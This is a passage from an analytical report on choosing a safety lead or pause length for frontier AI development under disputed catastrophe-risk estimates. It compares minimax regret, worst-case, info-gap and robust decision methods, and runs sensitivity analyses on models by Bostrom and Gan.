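| 5% | 6.0 months | 5.3 months |

A project with 12 months available can ignore the dispute over whether the 99 percent risk estimate is credible. It needs to know whether it can rule out the 25 percent estimate, because doing so would halve the recommended lead. Ruling out the 0.5 percent estimate instead would raise the recommended lead to the full 12 months.

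Some estimates are too doubtful to include fully but too serious to dismiss. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regret by that number. The degrees do not have to add up to one, so an adviser can lower one without raising the others. In the illustration, halving the regret of the 99 percent expert shortens the lead from unlimited to 42.8 months. Excluding that expert has the same effect, because the 75 percent expert then sets the upper limit. The method allows an estimate to be partly included, but choosing the degrees takes almost as much judgement as choosing weights.

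The truth may also be something no expert has described. Dominitz and Manski allow for this by adding an unspecified possibility, for which the decision-maker only sets limits on how much better or worse each option could turn out. For example, a lead might backfire in a way nobody has predicted. In the illustration, having no lead could be worse than having 12 months by up to 43 points, so an adviser using minimax regret to choose between the two would recommend no lead only if an unforeseen effect of the delay could do more harm than that.

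When there are only two options, the adviser often does not need to settle the exact range of estimates. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively without knowing the probability of illness. Under minimax regret, the doctor treats if the midpoint between the lowest and highest credible probabilities is above the level at which the two options are equally good. In the illustration, that level is about 2.7 percent for a choice between 12 months and no lead. If the lowest credible estimate is 0.5 percent, 12 months is the better choice whenever the highest is above 4.8 percent.

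## Choosing a lead that holds up under the least favourable assumptions

Minimax regret treats a needless delay as a mistake to weigh against a catastrophe. Robust methods are meant for decision-makers who care less about falling short of the best choice than about getting a tolerable outcome if the pessimists are right. An adviser who uses one starts from a range of assumptions and looks for a lead that gives a tolerable outcome even under the least favourable of them.

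### Planning for the worst estimate

The strictest method is to find the highest expected loss that any credible estimate gives each lead, then choose the lead for which that loss is lowest. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gave this method its theoretical basis. In its opening example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thought red unlikely in the second urn should prefer to bet on black there. But a person who considers every mixture possible and judges each bet by its worst case will value any bet on the second urn at nothing, because it might hold no balls of the chosen colour.

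Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses this way, as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as consistency between choices. A newer one, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes which of them a person prefers. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any third option, so it rules out the common preference about the urns. Another condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since a mixture can act as a hedge. The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set, so an adviser still has to decide which experts are credible.

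In the illustration, a higher risk at zero lead means a higher loss at every lead, so the 99 percent estimate is always the worst case. The method therefore gives the lead preferred by the expert who made that estimate, which is 78 months, or all 12 months if only 12 are available. The other four experts have no influence. An adviser could give them some by assigning every expert a weight of at least 10 percent. The worst weighting then gives the pessimist 60 percent, which makes the average risk at zero lead 70 percent and the best lead 71 months.

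Worst-case planning can also produce the opposite advice. Suppose nobody can rule out that safety research achieves nothing, so k might be zero. If the zero-lead risk is 99 percent, waiting in that case only adds to the loss, so the method gives a lead of zero. The project would avoid 1.2 points of loss from delay if k is zero, but give up an improvement of 43.5 points if k is 0.05. Minimax regret would avoid this because it compares the losses from the two mistakes. An adviser who plans for the worst should therefore leave out cases in which no available choice makes much difference.

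### Milder forms of caution

A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz lets an adviser consider the best case as well as the worst. The adviser chooses a weight for the worst case, gives the rest to the best case, and picks the lead that minimises the combined loss. In the illustration, the best lead is 64 months if the worst-case risk estimate of 99 percent and the best-case estimate of 0.5 percent get equal weight. It is 33 months if the worst case gets a tenth of the weight.

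Smooth ambiguity aversion uses all five experts' estimates. The adviser gives each expert a weight, as in an expected-value calculation, but counts large expected losses more than proportionally. For example, the adviser might square each expert's expected loss before averaging. A loss of 40 points then counts 16 times as much as a loss of 10, instead of four times as much. Higher powers express stronger aversion, and the result approaches worst-case planning as the power rises.

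| How the adviser treats the five estimates | Best lead with no limit |
|---|---|
| Worst case has a tenth of the weight, best case the rest | 33 months |
| Average loss (expected value) | 60 months |
| Average squared loss | 64 months |
| Worst and best cases weighted equally | 64 months |
| Average of losses raised to the fourth power | 68 months |
| Worst case only | 78 months |

When only 12 months are available, every method in the table gives the full 12. The Hurwicz rule does so once the worst case has only about 3 percent of the weight. The degree of caution matters mainly to governments that could get several years through an agreement. They have to choose that degree themselves, because evidence about AI can't determine how much they should dislike an unknown probability.

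### Setting a limit and testing the inputs

A decision-maker may find it easier to name an acceptable outcome than a degree of caution. Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from that outcome. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) contrasts it with worst-case planning, which requires the analyst to know how bad things could get. An analyst who doesn't know this can still ask how wrong the models could be before the outcome became unacceptable. In *Doing Our Best*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that people facing serious uncertainty should maximise this margin for error rather than the result their models predict.

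Suppose a government wants the remaining risk to be at most 5 percent. With 12 months of lead and k at 0.05, about 55 percent of the zero-lead risk remains, so the limit holds only if

p0 ≤ 0.05 / 0.549 ≈ 9 percent

If the zero-lead risk is 75 percent, the same 12 months are enough only if research is much more productive:

k ≥ ln(0.75 / 0.05) / 12 ≈ 0.23

That is well above 0.135, the highest rate in Gan's scenario, which applies when the developer pauses and moves computing power from capability research to safety. Starting from 25 percent, the project would need a k of 0.134, just below that maximum.

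To measure the margin for error, the analyst starts from a best estimate and lets both inputs get worse by the same proportion, h. With estimates of 25 percent for p0 and 0.05 for k, a lead of L months keeps the risk within the limit as long as

0.25(1 + h) × exp(−0.05(1 − h)L) ≤ limit

The table gives the largest h for two leads.

| Limit on remaining risk | Error tolerated with 6 months | Error tolerated with 12 months |
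|---|---|---|
| 15% | Fails even if the estimates are right | 6% |
| 20% | 6% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 42% |
| 30% | 43% | 56% |

A stricter limit on risk leaves less room for error. The estimates put the remaining risk at 13.7 percent after 12 months, but a government that promised to keep the risk to exactly that level would break its promise if either estimate were slightly optimistic. A longer lead always lowers the risk in this calculation, so the government has to decide separately how many months of delay it would accept.

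Ben-Haim also discusses what he calls the innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better but is much less certain. Suppose the zero-lead risk is 10 percent and the project has 12 months. A familiar research programme has a k of 0.03, which would leave a risk of 7 percent. A new programme that relies on AI researchers has an estimated k of 0.08, which would leave 3.8 percent, but it might achieve nothing. Only the familiar programme is sure to meet a limit of 8 percent. However, it is sure to miss a limit of 5 percent, which the new programme would meet if its k is at least 0.058.

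The right choice therefore depends on the limit, and in both cases we can tell which choice is more likely to succeed without assigning probabilities to k. Ben-Haim argues that this is often possible, though not always, so the more robust option is frequently also the one more likely to succeed.

The method can also measure how much better than expected the inputs would have to be for the risk to fall to a given level. With a 12-month lead and the estimates from the table, both inputs would have to be about 51 percent better before the risk could fall to 5 percent. A government could use this figure to choose between two plans that withstand equally large unfavourable errors in the estimates.

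### The dispute about local robustness

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich thinks that info-gap analysis cannot handle the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim designed it. Sniedovich (2022) dates the first written version of this criticism to 2006. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* supports it with theorems and concludes that the method is a simple case of worst-case planning as the statistician Abraham Wald formulated it. The method is also equivalent to an older measure, the radius of stability, which is the distance from a starting point to the nearest point of failure.

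Such a distance describes only how a plan performs near the starting estimate. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, warns against using it to measure robustness when the estimate could be badly wrong. A plan that survives every small error may fail for almost all larger ones, while a plan with a smaller radius may work for most of them.

Ben-Haim replies that every theory of robustness has to start from the analyst's models, and that doing so does not make the result local. The larger the errors a plan tolerates, the further from those models the analyst can trust it. The analyst has to judge whether the margin is large enough.

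The five estimates in the illustration show where this reply is weak. An adviser who starts from the most optimistic expert's 0.5 percent will find the 5 percent limit extremely robust, because it would hold even if the zero-lead risk were ten times the estimate and research achieved nothing. Yet three of the five experts give estimates above 5 percent, and an adviser who starts from 25 percent finds that the plan fails immediately. The measured robustness depends on which estimate the adviser starts from, and the experts disagree about which estimate is right.

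Ben-Haim's approach is more convincing when people share a rough model but don't know how large its errors are. When they don't share a model, the adviser can leave out the starting point and report only the boundary. A 12-month lead meets the 5 percent limit if the zero-lead risk is at most 6 percent when k is 0.02, or at most 27 percent when k is 0.14. Each expert can then see which side of the boundary their estimate falls on.

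### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertain inputs. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. It usually proceeds as follows:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
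2. Analysts run the model for each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. The group compares the options, changes them to remove the weaknesses it has found, and tests them again.

The group does not have to agree at the start on how likely each future is. People with opposite forecasts can accept the same plan for different reasons, or find that they disagree about only one condition. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions, and warns that searching for predictions can do harm when a problem is complex and contested.

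The climate study by Rennels and colleagues, whose regret results appear in the previous section, also shows how such an analysis finds weaknesses. It produced 10,000 temperature paths, one for each pairing of a policy with a set of assumptions. Peak warming averaged 2.6°C across all paths but reached 5°C in the worst. Under the most robust policy, the average was 2.2°C and the worst was 2.6°C, so the policy's main benefit was removing extreme outcomes.

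Rennels and colleagues then found that the largest regrets came mainly from assumptions about the relation between temperature and economic damage, and about future population, growth and emissions. The worst failures occurred when policy was weak and warming permanently slowed economic growth. A government can learn from this what its policy has to guard against, even if economists never agree on how likely such a slowdown is.

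The illustration allows a small version of the same search. Suppose the plan is to spend the whole available lead on safety work, and it fails if more than 5 percent risk remains. Combining the five zero-lead risks with three values of k (0.02, 0.05 and 0.14) and three available leads (3, 6 and 12 months) gives 45 cases. The plan fails in 26 of the 27 cases where the zero-lead risk is 25 percent or higher, and succeeds in all the others. The one exception combines a 25 percent risk with the full 12 months and the most productive research. All 26 cases still fail if the limit is raised to 10 percent.

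Doubling the lead to 24 months is not enough on its own, because at a k of 0.05 it still leaves a 23 percent risk for the expert whose initial estimate is 75 percent. But with a k of 0.14, a 24-month lead lowers even the most pessimistic expert's estimate to 3.4 percent. A government worried about the high estimates should therefore both negotiate for time and prepare to move computing power to safety research, because neither would be enough alone.

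The counts do not give a probability of failure. Adding more low-risk cases would make the plan look better without making it safer, so an adviser should report the conditions under which the plan fails rather than the share of cases that fail.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

A regulator may want to promise the public both that AI will never exceed a certain level of danger and that safety measures will not delay AI so long that a rival catches up. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

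In the main scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for all frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three. Under the deadline, each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan measures productivity relative to the rate that fits the AI Futures Project's example, which is 8.3 percent of later hazard a month. At a productivity of 0.5, the same research produces half as much knowledge.

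The hazard model sets a minimum that no policy can avoid. Without safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The developer therefore needs ln 57, or about 4.05 units of knowledge, by the time it finishes. At the fitted productivity, all its computing power would produce at most 0.236 units a month, which is where the earlier minimum of 17.2 months comes from. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months in total:

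minimum productivity = 17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

If the productivity of safety research might be less than 0.57 times the fitted value, the regulator cannot promise both. Pausing at a better moment would not help, because the knowledge would still take too long to produce.

This minimum is optimistic, since it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore also tests the practical policy from the discussion of lost services, in which the developer does only safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can repeat the original capability research with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety.

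At a productivity of 0.69, this learn-first policy only just succeeds, with the hazard reaching the ceiling at the very end. The year of learning produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the following 18 months produce 2.78, for a total of 4.74. This is 0.69 more than the 4.05 in the minimum because training the last model adds as much hazard as running it, and it takes 0.69 units to halve the hazard once more. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for the same policy at the fitted productivity.

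If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy could meet both requirements. A version of the learn-first policy that returns safety research to its usual 5 percent share after the first year needs a productivity of 1.08 to stay within the ceiling, so it exceeds the ceiling even if the fitted value is right.

### Why the lowest productivity matters

Under the learn-first policy, the dates don't depend on what research achieves, and higher productivity only makes each month safer, so a regulator who checks the ceiling at the lowest credible productivity has also checked it at every higher one. Checking it at the average productivity would not be enough. If productivity were equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6, the average of 1.0 would look comfortable, but the regulator would have a 50% chance of breaking at least one promise.

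The lowest credible productivity also shows how much a regulator would have to give up. A regulator who can rule out only productivities below 0.5 would need a ceiling of at least 0.082 a month, or a deadline of at least 16.4 months, and even these might not be enough. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no ceiling below the last model's unprotected hazard would be safe to promise. Worst-case reasoning is useful here only because evidence might establish a lower bound on productivity. A study showing that research is at least 0.69 times as productive as hoped would make the promise possible, even if it didn't estimate the most likely value.

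Estimates of the zero-lead risk also matter if the ceiling stays fixed. The next table keeps Gan's other assumptions and scales the hazard to match each estimate in the illustration.

| Zero-lead risk | No policy keeps both promises below | Learn-first policy keeps both from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Ceiling holds without safety research | Ceiling holds without safety research |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
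| 25% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Research would have to be only about a quarter more productive to satisfy the most pessimistic expert than to satisfy the expert at 75 percent, because the required knowledge grows with the logarithm of the hazard. Experts who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is could still agree that the promise is achievable, if they agree about how well research reduces the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would not agree that it is achievable, because they doubt that research on weaker systems protects against stronger ones.

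Gan's results depend on that kind of protection. If half of early knowledge stops working as capability rises, the learn-first policy needs productivity above the fitted value. A slower takeoff makes both promises easier to keep but increases the loss of services. With a takeoff of 36 months, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the loss of five-year services rises from 13 to 43 percent because customers receive nothing until month 48.

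The ceiling also allows a high total probability of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance. The learn-first policy has a much lower chance because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who wants to limit the total probability should cap cumulative hazard as well.

### Comparing rules across ten technologies

A regulator may prefer a rule that usually helps over a guarantee that might prove impossible. Gan compares several rules across ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how productive research is, how well knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after takeoff. Proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every version.

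| Rule | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Early 12-month pause with extra safety research | Risk falls 21 points | Risk falls 68 points |
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | Falls 15 points | Falls 71 points |
| Researchers may use only older models | Rises 12 points | Falls 36 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Rises 24 points | Falls 74 points |

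The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. It delays development until the hazard is low enough, so when research is unproductive, the developer spends a long time with dangerous models. At half the fitted productivity, it uses 25 months of lead, and at a quarter it uses 52, which no rival is likely to allow. At best, the early pause lowers the risk slightly less than the ceiling does, but it lowers the risk in every version, so a cautious regulator has good reason to prefer it.

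All ten versions assume that safety research helps at least a little. If it didn't help at all, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the restriction to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because both lengthen the time that people live with dangerous AI. These comparisons also leave out the rival's own AI.

### Preparations that pay at nearly any risk

Some measures are worth taking whichever expert is right. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives a formal test for them. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in the set. Worst-case planning is less strict because it compares only the lowest expected utilities. In the illustration, a 12-month lead fails the stricter test because the most optimistic expert prefers no lead. It would pass only if the assumed loss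 from each month of delay were below about 0.019 percentage points, less than a fifth of the value used in the illustration. Preparations that cause no delay can pass much more easily.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, looked for such measures in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research. It considers the risks serious but hard to measure, and does not recommend slowing down now. It set five criteria for a measure. The first is a low cost or a clear benefit even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. The measure should also target only serious and irreversible harm, and avoid holding back the use of existing AI, putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

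IFP makes 23 recommendations. The table shows how several of them could help in either case.

| Preparation | Benefit if the risk is low | Benefit if the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| More staff and money for the government's AI testing centre | Better advice on cyber, biological and financial risks | Officials can recognise danger and respond |
| Technology to verify how others use AI chips | Companies can prove that they keep dangerous virology data out of training | Rivals can check an agreement that extends the lead |
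| Protecting model weights from theft | Less industrial espionage | Rivals take longer to catch up |
| Stronger cybersecurity and pandemic defences | Fewer ordinary attacks and outbreaks | AI that escapes control can do less damage |
| Guidelines for very rapid progress | Little lost beyond planning time | Companies know how to move resources to safety |

IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the official US value of a life, lowering everyone's chance of death by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to the country's roughly 340 million people. At that value, a year of the centre's budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 1 in 40 million. Even for an expert who puts that probability at 0.5 percent, the centre would need to remove only one part in 200,000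 of the risk. With the much lower value of a life that Jones derives from the response to Covid-19, it would need to remove about nine times as much, which is still very little.

Work on verification is urgent despite its modest cost, because governments cannot buy the technology at the last minute. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on it, and no method is mature. A cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Without verification technology, a government that wanted an agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres, and an attempt to slow only the most dangerous research could turn into a general pause. Funding the work early keeps a longer lead possible without committing anyone to use it.

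Inexpensive measures may still fail, and some of the recommendations could do harm. Seven recommendations aim to extend the US lead through tighter export controls, action against distillation, and more electricity and data centres. An expert who puts the risk at 99 percent might object that more data centres will bring dangerous models sooner. Export controls could also make a capable rival more hostile, which in the model by Stafford and colleagues can lead it to deploy early. These measures may still be worthwhile, but a government would have to weigh them against these dangers. By contrast, it could begin work on pandemic defences and verification under any of the five estimates.

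## Finding which inputs move the recommendation

An adviser with uncertain inputs needs to know which ones would change the advice if they were wrong. Sensitivity analysis identifies them by changing the inputs and recalculating the lead. The simplest version, changing one input at a time, is quick and easy to explain, but it can mislead when the effect of one input depends on another, or when people who disagree about one input also disagree about a second.

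### How the best lead responds to each input

In the illustration, the lead with the lowest expected loss is

L* = (1/k) × ln(p0·k/c)

as long as p0·k is larger than c. Otherwise it is zero. The zero-lead risk and the price of a month appear only as a ratio inside the logarithm, so doubling the risk has the same effect as halving the price. Each adds ln(2)/k, or about 14 months when k is 0.05. A price ten times lower adds ln(10)/k, or 46 months.

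The slopes show the effect of small changes:

- For the zero-lead risk, the slope is 1/(k·p0). One more percentage point of risk adds four months to the best lead when the risk is 5 percent, but only 0.2 months when it is 99 percent.
- For the price of a month, the slope is −1/(k·c), so a higher price always shortens the lead.
- For the return on lead, the slope is [1 − ln(p0·k/c)]/k², which can be positive or negative.

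The last slope is zero when p0·k/c equals e, so the best lead is longest at

k = e·c/p0

and its length there is p0/(e·c). Below this rate, better research lengthens the lead because more months become worth taking. Above it, better research shortens the lead because the work is finished sooner. The expert at 5 percent would want the longest lead, 18.4 months, if k were 0.054. That is so close to the illustration's 0.05 that a small error in k hardly matters to this expert. For the expert at 75 percent, the longest lead is 23 years, at a k of only 0.0036.

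The table gives the best lead in months, with no limit on the months available.

| Zero-lead risk | k = 0.025 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 73.3 | 50.5 | 32.2 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 117.2 | 72.5 | 43.2 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 128.4 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 12.4 |

At 75 percent, the lead falls from 117 months to 12 months as research improves. The last column is an extreme test because the highest rate in Gan's scenario is 0.135.

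### Changing one input at a time

To run the test, the adviser chooses a starting value and a credible range for each input, then moves one input across its range while holding the others at their starting values. The next table starts from a risk of 25 percent, a k of 0.05 and a price of 0.1 points. The range for k covers the three ways of using a pause in Gan's scenario. The price ranges from 0.02 points, for a government that cares a great deal about future generations, to Bostrom's 0.2.

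| Input | Range | Best lead with no limit | Best lead with 12 months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-lead risk | 0.5 to 99% | 0 to 78 months | 0 to 12 months |
| Return on lead | 0.02 to 0.14 | 80 to 25 months | 12 months throughout |
| Price of a month | 0.02 to 0.2 points | 83 to 37 months | 12 months throughout |
| Available lead | 3 to 24 months | Does not apply | 3 to 24 months |

With no limit, the zero-lead risk has the widest effect, but the order of the inputs depends on the starting point. If the adviser starts from a risk of 75 percent instead, moving k across the same range changes the lead from 135 months to 33, a wider swing than any risk estimate produces.

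A wrong input can also change the recommended number of months a lot but add little to the loss. Suppose the project uses 50 months, which is best at the starting values. If the true risk is 0.5 percent, its loss is 4.6 percentage points higher than it would be with the best number of months for that risk. If the true risk is 99 percent, its loss is 3.2 points higher. A wrong k adds at most 1.8 points within the range, and a wrong price adds at most 1.0.

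For a project with a 12-month lead, it is more useful to calculate how far each input must move before the advice changes. From the same starting values, using all 12 months remains best until the zero-lead risk falls below 3.6 percent or the loss from each month used rises above 0.69 points, more than three times Bostrom's figure. The advice also changes if the return on lead falls below 0.004, because research then achieves too little, or rises above 0.38, because research then finishes early.

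### Changing several inputs together

Those margins hold only while the other inputs keep their starting values. The project should still use all 12 months if the risk falls from 25 to 5 percent, or if k falls from 0.05 to 0.02. But if both fall, p0·k is exactly 0.001, the same as the price, and the best lead is zero.

The adviser can find such cases by calculating the best lead for all 45 combinations of the five zero-lead risks, three values of k, the return on lead (0.02, 0.05 and 0.14), and three prices (0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 points). The best leads range from zero to 230 months. For each input, the adviser averages the best lead at each value and calculates how much of the total variance these averages account for. The zero-lead risk accounts for 42 percent, the return on lead for 22 percent and the price for 12 percent. The remaining 24 percent comes from how the inputs combine, which testing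 one input at a time misses.

The zero-lead risk ranks first largely because one expert estimated it at 0.5 percent. Without that estimate, the return on lead accounts for 35 percent of the variance and the zero-lead risk for 26 percent. The risk estimate mainly determines whether a lead is worth having, and the return on lead has more influence on how long it should be.

With 12 months available, all 27 combinations with a risk of 25 percent or more give the full 12 months. At 5 percent, five of the nine combinations do, and at 0.5 percent none gives more than nine months. So such a project mostly needs to know whether the risk is above or below a few percent.

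### When the inputs are linked

The 45 combinations count equally, although some of them describe views that hardly anybody holds. For example, if the adviser raises p0 to 99 percent and leaves k at 0.05, the combination describes an expert who expects disaster but thinks a year of research would remove almost half the risk.

The next table compares this test with the invented pairs from the expected-value discussion, where k falls from 0.1 for the two lowest risk estimates to 0.005 for the highest.

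| Zero-lead risk | Risk removed by 12 months, k fixed at 0.05 | Risk removed by 12 months, each expert's own k | Best lead with no limit, own k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0 months |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 3.5 points | 16 months |
| 25% | 11.3 points | 11.3 points | 50 months |
| 75% | 33.8 points | 16.0 points | 135 months |
| 99% | 44.7 points | 5.8 points | 320 months |

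The benefit of a 12-month lead keeps rising with the estimated risk if the rate k is the same for every expert, but it falls sharply at the highest risk estimates if each expert's own rate is used. Using a fixed rate therefore overstates the benefit of the lead for the most pessimistic expert and understates how long that expert would be willing to wait.

An adviser can avoid this by changing each risk estimate together with its author's return on lead.

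### Variants of Bostrom's model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculates the best delay under many assumptions about what people value. One variant discounts future years of life. A yearly discount rate, ρ, simply joins the death rate before launch (m0) and the rate of safety progress (r) in the numerator of the basic formula:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r + ρ)/(m0 − m1)]

The table gives the best delay when the initial risk is 80 percent.

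| Risk removed per year | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 14.9 years | 15.8 years | 16.9 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |

When research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, r is about 0.01 and m0 + r is 0.035. A 3 percent discount rate raises the sum to 0.065, and dividing by the small r turns that increase into 61 more years. When research removes 50 percent a year, r is about 0.69, so the same discount rate raises the sum by only 4 percent and adds less than a month.

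Bostrom also allows for life after superintelligence being better than life now, which brings the launch forward by an amount that depends on the discount rate. The next table keeps the 80 percent risk and the 1 percent yearly progress. The 3 percent column is Bostrom's, and the other figures come from the same model.

| Life after superintelligence | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
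| As good as now | 14 years | 76 years |
| Twice as good | 13 years | 27 years |
| Ten times as good | 12 years | 2.6 months |

Discounting alone adds 61 years to the delay, and doubling the quality of later life alone removes one year. With both changes, the model gives a delay of 27 years, compared with about 74 if their separate effects are added. When later life is ten times as good, discounting shortens the delay because impatient people want that life to start soon.

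If people also dislike gambling with their lifespan, the 27 years become 32. This dislike matters more near the point where waiting becomes worthwhile. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, it makes people who think later life is twice as good wait about 13 months instead of launching at once.

The death rate during the delay could also change. Bostrom tests this in the model with phases of safety progress. The next table assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists and that progress in the slower phase is 5 percent a year.

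| Death rate during the pause | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 26.4 years |
| Falls, with a lower discount rate (1.5%) | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 43.0 years |

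Bostrom considers a rise more likely than a fall around the time such AI arrives, partly because new medicines must go through trials and take years to reach most people. For a project with a 12-month lead, the rise would matter mainly at an initial risk of around 20 percent, where it cuts the best pause from more than a year to about six months. Anyone who puts the initial risk at 50 percent or above would still use all 12 months.

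### Variants of Gan's model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, keeping to Gan's monthly ceiling uses 12 months of lead at the fitted productivity, about 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter.

These figures assume that full-speed development still carries a 75 percent risk, and that choice ties two inputs together. If research is less productive, the developer's ordinary safety work also protects less, so the total can stay at 75 percent only if the models are less dangerous to begin with. Gan also runs the test with the models' underlying danger fixed.

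| What stays fixed | Productivity | Lead used | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree at the fitted value | 1 | 12 months | 75% | 64% |
| Full-speed risk | 0.5 | 25 months | 75% | 82% |
| Full-speed risk | 0.25 | 52 months | 75% | 95% |
| Danger of the models | 0.5 | 33 months | 94% | 88% |
| Danger of the models | 0.25 | 76 months | 98% | 99% |

At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling raises the risk in one version and lowers it in the other. An adviser who trusts the experts' overall risk estimates should keep the full-speed risk fixed. An adviser with better evidence about how dangerous unprotected models are should keep that danger fixed instead. In both versions, the developer needs far more than the 12 months it has.

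Gan tests lower values of the full-speed risk but lowers the ceiling along with them. The ceiling falls from 0.0492 a month at a 75 percent risk to 0.0102 at 25 percent and 0.0018 at 5 percent, so the developer always needs the same amount of safety knowledge. As a result, at 25, 10 or 5 percent, no policy can keep both the ceiling and the 12-month deadline if productivity is below 0.57, and the policy of learning first still needs 0.69, exactly as at 75 percent. With a fixed ceiling, the thresholds fall with the risk, as in the previous section, so Gan's result gives no reason to ignore the risk when choosing a lead.

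Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months barely changes the lead that a ceiling requires. If the ceiling is again set so that the developer needs 12 months of lead at the fitted productivity, it needs 26 months at half that productivity and 53 at a quarter. The best time to pause changes much more. If half of early knowledge stops working by the end, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, although pausing then instead of immediately lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. Gan considers 36 months a slow case. The forecasts he cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

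In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan tests a rule that uses no lead. The developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, while capability research continues at its usual pace. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff. The rule cuts a full-speed risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, and a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 14 percent. It removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard in both cases.

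The outcome depends more on what research can achieve. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The rule leaves a risk of 43 percent if the pause would lower it to 30 percent instead, and 58 percent if the pause would lower it only to 50. With a 36-month takeoff, the rule leaves 25 percent, because the developer has twice as long to learn before its models become most dangerous.

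The full-speed risk also has no effect on whether safety research should take computing power from customers or from capability research, which would use up some of the lead. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers is better. Taking it from capability research becomes better if that research normally uses more than 64 percent of the developer's computing power, because each percentage point taken from a larger share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. The better source can also change if customers value extra services much less as they receive more of them.

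### Ranking the inputs

The ranking depends mainly on whether the project can choose a lead of several years. It assumes that the decision-maker has already settled on a price between 0.02 and 0.2 points.

| Input | No limit on the lead | 12 months available |
|---|---|---|
| Available lead | Does not apply | First: each month gained or lost changes the advice by a month |
| Zero-lead risk | Second for the length of the lead, but first if the risk might be below about 2% | Second: matters below about 3.6% |
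| Return on lead | First for the length of the lead | Third: at a risk of 25%, matters below 0.004 or above 0.38 |
| Price of a month | Third | Fourth: at a risk of 25%, matters above 0.69 points |

A moral disagreement can overturn the ranking in the middle column. If all future people count equally, the risk reduction needed to justify delay falls to 0.00000001 points, and the best lead at a 25 percent risk becomes 31 years. No plausible error in k changes the best lead that much at that risk. With 12 months available, the disagreement makes no difference because both sides would use all 12.

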